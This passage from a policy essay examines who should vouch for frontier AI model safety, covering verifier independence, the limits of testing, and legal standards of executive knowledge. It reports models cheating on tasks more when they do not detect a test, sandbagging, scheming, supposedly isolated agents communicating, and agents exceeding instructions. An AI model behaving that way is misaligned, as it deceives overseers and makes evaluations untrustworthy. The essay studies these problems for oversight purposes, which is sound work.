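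OpenAI described a similar arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison holds for daily access, since people who can talk to engineers over several months will learn things that a visiting auditor would miss. But METR is at Anthropic by agreement, whereas a bank examiner's powers come from law, and the bank can't edit the examiner's findings or end the arrangement.

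The publication terms matter as much as the access. A redaction could remove the one figure a reader needs, and if OpenAI delayed a report until after a launch, it would come too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model on the first day. Under the FRONTIER Act, the public version of a verifier's report would have to describe and justify each redaction, and the government could demand the full text.

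### Private verifiers or government examiners

If independence matters, a public official could sign instead. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed government examiners. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed a regulator modeled on the one for aviation.

A developer could not choose a lenient government examiner or dismiss a strict one. An official could also compare the model's answers with classified information about weapons, which most private verifiers will never see, and might have the power to stop a release. Legitimacy also matters, because deciding whether a model's benefits outweigh some chance of a catastrophe means deciding what risks other people should bear, and voters have more control over an official than over a partner in a private firm.

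Government oversight has also failed. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of the plane's safety review to Boeing employees, partly because it lacked the staff and expertise to do everything itself. An AI regulator would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists that the developers want to hire. Public examiners can also become too close to an industry. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its regulator to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the firms it supervised. Congress voted to abolish the agency three years later.

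Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, partly because they doubt that governments alone would have the expertise, capacity and agility to do the audits. They would add an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit like the PCAOB that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The FRONTIER Act similarly has private verifiers do the technical work, lets the Commerce Department revoke their licenses, and has a public official decide whether to suspend a model.

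Anthropic showed congressional offices a draft bill that would have private evaluators register with the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since said it will revise the draft. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) quotes the company's head of federal affairs as saying that the text left out some measures the company would eventually like to see in law.

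### Auditors who depend on their clients

In 2000 Enron paid its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other services, so Andersen could have lost more than the audit fee by displeasing Enron's managers. Private AI verifiers would face a similar temptation to please their clients.

The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this problem. It bars a compliance auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars the developer from making the auditor's fee depend on the results. A verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry, under conflict-of-interest rules that the Commerce Department would write. But very few developers are large enough to need a verifier, so a specialist verifier might have only two clients, whereas an accounting firm with hundreds can afford to lose one. The bill itself does not stop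 a developer from replacing a verifier whose reports it dislikes.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better arrangement. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment. For a randomly chosen group of factories, researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became far less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

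Congress could copy the first two changes fairly easily. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Commerce Department collect fees from large developers to pay for their registration, and a broader fee could pay for verifiers that the department assigns. Brundage and colleagues also want alternatives to having the audited company pay, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

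Repeating the measurements would be harder for AI models. An inspector in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again to check the auditor's number. A second verifier can rerun a model's tests and catch invented results, but cannot measure the chance of a catastrophe to check the first verifier's opinion.

### Immunity for licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would almost entirely prevent people harmed in a catastrophe from suing a verifier that did poor work. A verifier that held a license when it assessed a model would be immune from claims for losses caused by a catastrophic risk of that model.

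The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The definition covers only a verifier who acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of an obvious risk that made harm highly likely to outweigh any benefit. Victims would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and they could not demand internal documents until the verifier had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

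If a verifier carelessly skips a test it had promised to run, and the model then helps someone kill a hundred people, the families would almost certainly lose a lawsuit against the verifier. The exception to the verifier's immunity requires a wrongful purpose, and carelessness is not one. A business that lost $2 billion of property could not use the exception even if the verifier had lied. The yearly compliance auditor, who answers the narrower question, does not get this immunity.

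Supporters of immunity for verifiers argue that without it, the most careful organizations might refuse the work. A single catastrophe could cost more than any verifier is worth, and Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers already exclude harm from AI. The immunity does not cover developers, so victims could still sue the company that made the model and earned money from it.

The Commerce Department must also revoke a verifier's license if a model the verifier approved turns out to lack acceptable protections, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. That is a serious threat to an organization with no other business. It might also encourage verifiers to list every conceivable weakness, as Andreessen Horowitz predicted executives would do under SB 1047. The bill sets no fine for verifiers, but a general federal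 law against lying to government agencies would probably apply to their reports.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a narrower protection, for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices, designed to avoid a gap in liability. The bill gives licensed verifiers immunity even if they did the assessment badly. Congress could remove that immunity for reckless work and still protect a competent verifier from being ruined by an honest mistake.

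### Outsiders who do not understand the model either

Having an outside expert sign instead of the chief executive closes the briefing gap and reduces the conflict of interest, but it does not narrow the explanation gap. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test may mislead the outsider too.

Supporters can reply that outsiders are more willing to admit what they do not know. A chief executive who writes "we cannot tell whether this model is safe" may lose a launch, but an independent verifier would lose much less. The FRONTIER Act also requires verifiers to describe anything that limited their assessment of the developer's framework, and the government must revoke a verifier's license if advances in technology make its methods obsolete. Outsiders may also think of tests that the company's staff did not.

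The effect on executives is more worrying. A chief executive who knows that an outside partner will sign the assessment has less reason to question the head of safety, and can say after an accident that the experts approved the model. The law often lets people in charge rely on experts, within limits. The partner cannot hire more evaluators, delay the launch or order an engineer to restore a filter. Executives can, but if they stop asking questions, they may be the last to hear about a problem.

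Sarbanes-Oxley avoids this at larger companies by requiring signatures from both the executives and the auditor. A short amendment to the FRONTIER Act could do the same. A developer already has 14 days after an assessment to tell the verifier what it will do about the recommendations, and 30 days to report to the government. The chief executive could sign the report to the government and attest that the company gave the verifier everything the verifier asked for and took the steps it claims. Neither statement requires the executive to understand the model, and the verifier would be in a good position to contradict a false one.

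## What can be known about a model's behavior on the day of signing

An executive or outside verifier who signs for a model can know no more about it than the best experts who have tested it. The four views differ first on how much those experts can establish before release. Anyone who vouches for the product itself needs testing that can justify a conclusion about how it will behave.

A perfect test record is the most favorable evidence a developer could have, and a short calculation shows the most it can prove.

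### The 3/n bound

Suppose that a model has a fixed chance p of failing on any one request, and that testers try n requests picked at random from the kind it will receive in use. The model passes one test with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, it passes all n with probability (1 − p)^n. Even a model that fails fairly often can get through a short series by luck, so the testers look for the failure rate at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

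(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the model's failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. If it were higher than 3/n, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in n trials.

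| Clean trials | Highest failure rate consistent with the record | Failures per million requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Cutting the bound to a tenth takes ten times as many tests. If an expert needed ten minutes to grade each answer, 3 million tests would take about 250 years of full-time work. A service that then answered 100 million requests a day could still fail 100 times a day. That record would be excellent if each failure were a wrong opening time for a restaurant, but terrible if each were a set of instructions for growing a pathogen. Waymo can collect evidence on this scale because its cars drive in ordinary traffic every day, but nobody can wait for millions of real attempts at a biological attack.

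### Utah's AI prescribing pilot

Utah is loosening its oversight of an AI system in stages of 100 and up to 500 patients, the two smallest numbers in the table. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI issues initial acne prescriptions to adults based on a questionnaire and face scans. *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Lund, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must approve each prescription before the patient receives it. For up to 500 patients after that, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterward. In the last stage, physicians check a 10% sample each month and any case with a side effect. To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement from physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

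If the pilot had no serious adverse events in 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as 0.6%, or six patients in every thousand.

Even the 3% figure is too favorable to the AI, because two doctors will have checked everything the first 100 patients received. A clean first stage would show how the AI and the doctors performed together. The only evidence about the AI alone would be how often the doctors agreed with it. If they rejected 5 prescriptions out of 100, just meeting the target, the long-run rejection rate could plausibly be about 10%. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the company says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. But agreement measures whether the AI matches doctors, who can make the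 same mistakes.

Utah requires a longer record from another company, Legion, whose AI handles prescription renewals and must refer patients to a clinician if they show signs of suicidality or mania. The Utah Office of AI Policy requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. If none of those 1,250 requests led to serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm would be about 0.24%.

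The acne pilot is a reasonable risk even though these numbers look weak for a medical product. The system can only choose among preapproved treatments, cannot offer pills, and does not cover severe acne. Doctors also have decades of evidence about the creams. Most of what Utah knows about the worst case therefore comes from these restrictions rather than from the patient count. A general-purpose model can write anything, so its developer has to rely much more on tests.

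### Repeated questions are not independent trials

The bound assumes that every trial adds new information, but an experiment by Google researchers shows how easily trials in a large test can fail to do so. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants, and the researchers put each question to 18 models six times.

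On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 right answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86%, and the best reached 92%. The researchers had kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these results don't show how often the models fail in everyday use. But a user who needs the same simple task done correctly every time would learn little from the single-try score.

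If a model with a 3% error rate made its mistakes at random, it would answer a question correctly 16 times in a row only about 60% of the time. The top models did better because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the leader, had a 97.8% chance of answering a question correctly on one try and a 97.9% chance of answering it correctly at least once in four tries, so it nearly always missed the same questions.

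Clustering can make the 3/n bound too low. If six runs of 544 questions were all clean, a developer might count 3,264 trials and claim a failure rate below about 0.09%. But if the model nearly always repeats its first result on each question, the developer effectively has only 544 trials and can claim only a rate below about 0.55%.

Testers learn much more from rewording a question than from repeating it. Kelly and colleagues found that failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the others, so each variant was nearly a separate trial. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which produced 78 failures in 108 runs (72%). The other three variants together produced 11 failures in 324 runs (3%). A tester who had written only those three would have estimated a 3% failure rate and missed the fourth variant, which used the same logic and was no harder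 for a person.

Requests in real use differ from test questions in far more ways than that. Nolla's first patients will be adults in Utah who chose to download an app, so their results would be weak evidence about teenagers elsewhere.

### Attackers, repeated tries and later changes

Someone who wants a weapon does not send typical requests. Suppose one phrasing in ten million gets past a model's safeguards. Random testing would almost certainly miss it, and the 3/n bound would still be correct for the average request. But an attacker who finds that phrasing, or reads about it online, can reuse it, and the safeguards will then fail close to 100% of the time.

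Attackers can also try repeatedly. If the model fails on 0.1% of attempts, the bound after 3,000 clean tests, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A company can reduce this risk by banning accounts that keep trying, so a claim about the model may depend on a control outside the model.

A clean test record also applies only to the version tested. If testers find a failure and retrain the model, they have to start counting again, since the old passes came from a different model. Even a change of settings can matter. Kelly and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. Its score for runs of 16 was 68% at the highest level and 35% at the low one. A company could lower the effort level to save money without changing the model itself. Brundage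 and colleagues therefore want new releases and serious incidents to trigger fresh reviews, with automated monitoring in between.

Companies can also be mistaken about the conditions of their own tests, so a sincere statement about a safeguard can be false. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI test agents had been communicating.

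### Models that recognize a test

All of these problems would exist even if a model behaved the same way in tests as in use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well models can tell the two apart. The team, from the research program LASR Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models which were which, using the questions that worked best for each model. Given a random test and a random real conversation, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

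A model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider unprompted whether it is being tested, and its behavior may not change if it does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether such awareness affects behavior. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that mentioning being tested had little effect on the behavior of open-weight reasoning models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark with simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. However, the two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways, and *SayDo* reports no systematic effect on outcomes.

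A small experiment on a newer model is more worrying. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But because only one line changed, the cause is easier to identify than in the robot study.

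More tests would not solve this problem. If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, 3 million clean trials would put a very low upper bound on its failure rate in tests but almost no bound on its failure rate in use. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

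### Abilities that testers fail to elicit

Testers face a related difficulty when they try to show that a model cannot do something dangerous. Getting a model to reveal what it can do is called elicitation. Testers can prove that a model has an ability by eliciting it once and verifying the result, but a hundred failures prove only that their methods did not elicit it. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex for long-range autonomy had the same limit.

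The choice of question can greatly change the result. In some of Li and colleagues' trials, GPT-5.4 identified at most 5% of the test transcripts as tests when asked about the likely motivation behind the conversation, but more than 89% of the same transcripts when asked about their origin. A team that asked only about motivation could have sincerely reported that the model could not recognize those tests. Reasoning effort also matters. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8% for runs of 16 with reasoning set to the minimum and 45% with it turned up.

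A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. And people outside the company will have months to experiment, perhaps with tools that did not exist on the day of signing. To argue that a model lacks an ability, a developer therefore has to show that its testers tried at least as hard as a capable attacker would. The testers might train the model further on the task, give it specialist software and hire experts to guide it. The argument is fairly strong if the model still fails at even the easier steps, but weaker if it almost succeeds, because a slightly better method might work.

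### How a safety case joins the evidence

Developers can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, which California requires of automated vehicle makers. A safety case breaks an overall claim into smaller ones and lists the evidence and assumptions behind each, so a reader who doubts the conclusion can find the step that fails. For the form in the earlier example, the overall claim might be that releasing the model will not meaningfully raise the chance of a biological attack. The company could argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, that filters would block dangerous answers, or that staff would notice and stop anyone who kept trying.

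Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* makes an argument from inability about scheming, in which a model knowingly and deceptively pursues a goal its developer did not intend. The researchers tested whether a model could work out facts about its own situation and get around oversight, two abilities they consider prerequisites for scheming. They argue that a model that fails these tests very likely could not scheme successfully in use. They made this case for the Gemini models available at the time.

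An argument like this does not require anyone to know what the model is trying to do. But it depends on good elicitation, and it no longer holds once a model passes the tests. Recognizing a test is itself a form of situational awareness, so developers may not be able to rely on such arguments for much longer.

They would then have to rely more on safeguards, and it would again matter whether those safeguards fail independently. If a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests and a monitor catches 90% of the rest, only one in a thousand gets through, if the two fail independently. But a request disguised as chemistry homework might get past both, in which case the monitor adds almost nothing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) also reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

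A safety case written for a model's release may come too late to address some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before the public can use it. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Still, tests of the final version cannot establish what an earlier version did inside the company.

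### What interpretability can add in late 2026

Interpretability lets researchers look for evidence inside a model instead of relying on its answers. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) recounts that they can sometimes detect that a model is distinguishing tests from real use even when it does not say so. Anthropic uses such methods in its audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores how strongly the internal evidence connects the model's recognition of a test to something it did. This evidence linked recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

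A signer who knows only that figure cannot tell whether the model would have behaved worse in those cases if it had not recognized the test, or by how much. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of either. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. A developer could run its safety tests with and without such an adjustment and publish both failure rates. But Hua's team knew what to look for because it had trained the model to behave that way, and nobody can be sure that adjusting an ordinary commercial model removes all of its test recognition.

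Interpretability is therefore better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels et al., 2024) reports a similar view from 15 experts interviewed early that year. They thought explanation methods could help developers find biases and faults, but expected them to contribute little to certification, which needs complete and correct information about a system. The tools have improved since then and can now support a claim that researchers looked for a particular warning sign using methods that had found it in other models, but they cannot yet show that a model has no hidden objective.

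### A ranking of claims

The table ranks claims by how well a developer's best experts could support them on the day of signing.

| Claim | Support available | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company ran certain tests on a certain version | Very strong: its own records | Missing or false records |
| The tests had certain results | Strong: logs and graded answers | Grading errors or omitted runs |
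| The model has a certain ability | Strong: one verified success | A faulty test, or an answer it had memorized |
| Failures in ordinary use are below a certain rate | Moderate: many varied trials that resemble real use | Unfamiliar requests or later changes |
| Safeguards withstand a certain amount of expert attack | Moderate: red-team results | A more skilled or patient attacker |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Weak to moderate: serious elicitation that fell far short | Better methods, new tools or sandbagging |
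| The model behaves as well in use as in tests | Weak: comparisons and internal evidence | Test recognition that nobody detected |
| The model will never cause a certain harm | None | A single case |

The order would change for a narrower product such as Nolla's system, which can only choose from a list. Its developer can prove that it will never prescribe an opioid, as long as the software enforces the list. AISI states that developers "cannot yet guarantee" that general-purpose models will always behave as intended.

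Some research that would strengthen the weaker claims is already under way. Researchers can check whether a detection method works by trying it on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applies this idea to models that recognize a test without mentioning it. Researchers could extend it to dangerous abilities by hiding them in 100 models and asking testers to find them without knowing which models have them. If the testers found 95, failing to find a dangerous ability in a new model would be much stronger evidence that the ability is absent than it is now, although abilities that arise in ordinary training might be harder to find.

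More realistic tests would help with claims about everyday use. One method takes a real conversation and has the tested model rewrite the last reply. Li and colleagues found that even replacing nine messages did not remove the influence of the model that wrote the originals, so testers will need better ways to imitate real use. Brundage and colleagues also want the leading developers to begin trials of the two highest levels of auditing, so that auditors can learn which methods work before anyone has to rely on them.

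## When not knowing excuses a signer and when it does not

No signer can know that a model will never cause a particular harm, and the law seldom punishes executives for not knowing what nobody could have known at the time. But many false statements about AI models will concern facts that somebody at the company already knew or could have found out in an afternoon. Whether a signer can plead ignorance of those facts depends largely on the state of mind the law requires for liability.

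In the earlier example, an engineer relaxed a filter on Monday, after the safety team's tests. On Tuesday the chief executive signs the statement "The safeguards on the version we are releasing are the ones our safety team tested." The statement is false, but the signer could be lying, blameless, or somewhere in between.

| State of mind | What the chief executive did | A law that would cover this |
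|---|---|---|
| Knowing | Read the engineer's notice of the change and signed anyway | Section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley |
| Willfully blind | Strongly suspected a change and told staff to hold back the change log until after the signing | The same, because US courts usually treat willful blindness as knowledge |
| Reckless | Remembered late filter changes before two earlier launches, realized it could have happened again, and signed without checking | The False Claims Act, on false claims for federal money |
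| Negligent | Never thought about late changes, although a careful executive would have asked | Australian directors' duty of care |
| None (strict liability) | Asked everyone and read the log, but the engineer had not recorded the change | Section 11 of the Securities Act, for the company itself |

Each law sets a minimum level of fault, and signers in the rows above that level are also liable. If a law requires recklessness, the first three executives would be liable and the last two would not. Legislatures rarely apply the bottom row to individuals. Even John Park, the food company chief convicted over rodents in a warehouse, could have argued that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

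Courts don't always agree on where one row ends and the next begins. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction for securities cases, a defendant can be reckless about a danger so obvious that the defendant could not have missed it. An executive who never thought about late filter changes might count as reckless if half the company had been complaining about them.

### Avoiding the facts

The leading US case on willful blindness, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), was a patent dispute over a deep fryer. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the Hong Kong manufacturer Pentalpha bought a fryer from the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any US patents, but did not mention the copying. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote a favorable opinion.

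SEB could win only if Pentalpha knew that its customers' sales would infringe a patent. The Court held that willful blindness was enough, provided the defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning it. Pentalpha met both conditions. Its chief executive knew that products made for overseas markets usually carry no US patent markings, and the Court could think of no reason to keep the lawyer uninformed except to deny knowledge later.

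An AI developer could easily repeat this mistake. If it hired an outside evaluator but withheld its own failed tests, the evaluator's favorable report would help prove that the chief executive had been avoiding the truth.

An executive who can't explain a neural network is not willfully blind for that reason alone, because nobody has the explanation and the executive has done nothing to avoid it. Willful blindness also requires believing that a fact is highly probable, so it can fail to cover rare dangers. Suppose the head of safety estimates a one-in-twenty chance that another week of testing would show the model can help make a pathogen, and the chief executive cancels the tests. One in twenty is not a high probability, so this is probably not willful blindness, even if the decision was deliberate. Recklessness would fit better, since it requires only awareness of a substantial and unjustified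 risk, and a 5% chance may well be substantial if thousands of people could die.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, the only dissenter, argued that willful blindness isn't knowledge, because people can think something is probably true and still conclude that it isn't. He also doubted that the two are always equally blameworthy, and suggested that blame might depend on someone's reasons for staying blind. AI companies sometimes have good reasons. For example, a developer may keep the details of its pathogen tests from everyone who doesn't need them, including the chief executive, because a leak would be dangerous. The executive should then make sure that someone with access has read the results and can report on them candidly.

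### Private beliefs and ambiguous words

Signers who know all the facts sometimes use vague wording as their excuse. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023), the vague words were "usual and customary". Federal health programs often capped their payments for a drug at the pharmacy's usual and customary price. SuperValu and Safeway ran discount programs but reported their higher retail prices. The people suing them on the government's behalf had evidence that the companies regarded the discounted prices as the usual ones.

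A lower court had ruled for the companies because someone else could reasonably have read the phrase their way. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that whether the companies acted knowingly under the False Claims Act depends on what they believed when they submitted the claims, not on an interpretation that they or anyone else might have thought of afterward.

Phrases such as "meaningful help" and "adequate safeguards" have at least as many reasonable readings. Under the SuperValu rule, an executive who honestly holds a narrow reading has a defense, but one who believes that a model gives meaningful help to a weapon maker and signs only because a lawyer has found a narrower reading does not. Executives therefore have a reason to write down their interpretations early. When OpenAI called its own framework ambiguous in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, it could at least point to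 the explanation of its reading in the safety report published with the model.

The False Claims Act covers only claims on government money, so it would apply to an AI developer mainly through sales to federal agencies. But liability under other fraud laws also depends in part on whether the speaker honestly believed the statement.

### Richard Scrushy and the problem of proof

When a law depends on what executives believed, prosecutors need convincing evidence of that belief. They learned this in 2005, in the first test of Sarbanes-Oxley's criminal certification rule. HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals and clinics, had overstated its earnings by $2.7 billion. Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, and five former finance chiefs testified against its founder and former chief executive, Richard Scrushy. The jury still acquitted him on all 36 counts, according to CBS News'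 *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted*.

Scrushy did not testify. His lawyers argued that the finance chiefs had committed the fraud and hidden it from him. A former federal prosecutor told CNN/Money (2005) that this was probably the first time "I didn't know" had worked for a former chairman or chief executive. A jury had convicted WorldCom's Bernard Ebbers that March despite the same defense.

Scrushy's signature made little difference to the result. In The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*, a securities lawyer explains that if the jury had decided Scrushy knew of the fraud, it would logically have found that he had filed a false certificate too. A certification charge that requires knowledge gives prosecutors another count without making knowledge easier to prove. It can also give a cynical executive a reason not to ask questions, because someone who hears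 a bad answer can no longer sign honestly. The doctrine of willful blindness only partly solves this problem, since prosecutors would have to prove that the executive had a strong suspicion and deliberately avoided confirming it.

The acquittal is weak support for future defendants, though. Scrushy was tried in his home city, where he was a well-known donor, and the judge replaced a sick juror shortly before the verdict. In a shareholder lawsuit, which required less proof than the criminal case, a judge sitting without a jury found in 2009 that he "knew of and participated in" the false reports (Claims Journal, 2009). In 2011 he lost his appeal against the $2.9 billion judgment (Norton, 2011, *Ala. High Court Upholds $3B Scrushy Fraud Verdict*).

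### Honest directors who did not read closely enough

Scrushy's defense would not have worked under a law that punishes carelessness. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), the Federal Court of Australia found that all the directors of Centro, a group of shopping center companies, had broken the law by approving the group's 2007 accounts. The judge accepted that they were intelligent, experienced and conscientious, and nobody suggested that they had been dishonest.

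Those accounts classified about A$1.5 billion of one Centro group's short-term debt as long-term. They also did not disclose guarantees of about US$1.75 billion that the group had given after the financial year ended, so readers could not see how much Centro might soon have to repay. The directors had relied on management and on outside auditors, who had let the errors through.

The judge allowed directors to delegate the preparation of accounts and the daily running of the company. But before approving the accounts, they had to read and understand them, compare them with what they already knew, and ask about anything that didn't fit. The directors knew, or should have known, about the debts and guarantees, and they needed only basic accounting to see that debts due within a year were misclassified. The judge answered the argument that such a duty would deter people from serving on Australian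 boards by saying that directors are generally well paid and that the job would continue to attract capable people.

In its penalty judgment, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey (No 2)* (2011), the Federal Court of Australia noted that the chairman, Brian Healey, had failed to question management, the audit committee or the other directors about the errors. He had never asked for the formal declaration about the accounts that Australian law required the chief executive and finance chief to give the board. The court refused to excuse him, but it only declared that he had broken the law and ordered him to pay a share of the regulator's costs.

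A chief executive is in much the same position if a summary says that the model passed every test but the table of results shows that one test ended early. The executive doesn't need to understand neural networks to notice the discrepancy. Under *Healey*, a briefing gap is therefore unlikely to be an excuse, at least if the missing fact was in papers the executive had or obviously should have requested. Scattered knowledge is harder to judge, because neither the evaluators' report nor the engineer's looked wrong by itself.

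Careful reading can't close the explanation gap, but the gap doesn't excuse carelessness. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that negligence law requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. Published incidents show that AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions, so a company cannot call such harm unforeseeable merely because nobody could predict what a particular agent would do. Blycha and colleagues use this argument to promote a legal registry for AI agents, but it is sound without one. An executive who knows that a model may behave in ways nobody can explain has reason to limit what it can do and to avoid signing as if its behavior were predictable.

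### Reasonable steps in UK finance

The UK applies a similar duty to named managers at banks and other financial firms. If a firm breaks a rule, regulators can penalize the senior manager responsible for the part of the business where it happened if that manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had taken those steps. It dropped this plan before the duty took effect in 2016, so the regulator has to prove they did not.

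The duty applies to technology that the manager did not build. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many then had trouble using their accounts. Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, although nobody accused him of hiding anything. He had not made sure that the bank got enough assurance from its main supplier that the supplier was ready to run the new system.

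Applied to AI, "reasonable steps" could mean anything from asking the vendor for its test results to commissioning new tests. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), Parliament's Treasury Committee criticized UK regulators for a "wait-and-see" approach. It called on the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on matters including how much assurance senior managers need about AI. The FCA has maintained that existing rules, including the senior managers' duty, already apply to AI and that special rules are unnecessary. The duty can apply without special rules, as it applied to Abarca without a separate chapter on computer migrations. But regulators had supervised outsourced computer systems for years before TSB's failure. Without guidance, a bank manager who buys a language model may learn which steps were reasonable only after something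 goes wrong.

### What an opinion implies

Much of what executives say about models is opinion rather than fact. "We believe our safeguards are adequate" is true in one sense if the speaker believes it, even if the safeguards later fail.

The US Supreme Court considered a sentence of this kind in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, said in the registration statement for its share offering that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and investors sued. SCOTUSblog's *An opinion on opinions* (2015) summarizes the two positions. Omnicare argued that it could be liable only if it had not genuinely held the opinion, while the pension fund leading the case argued that a false opinion was enough.

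The Court rejected both. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015) explains that an opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But a company can be liable if it did not sincerely hold the opinion. It can also be liable for a sincere opinion if it left out important facts about what it had investigated or knew, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume.

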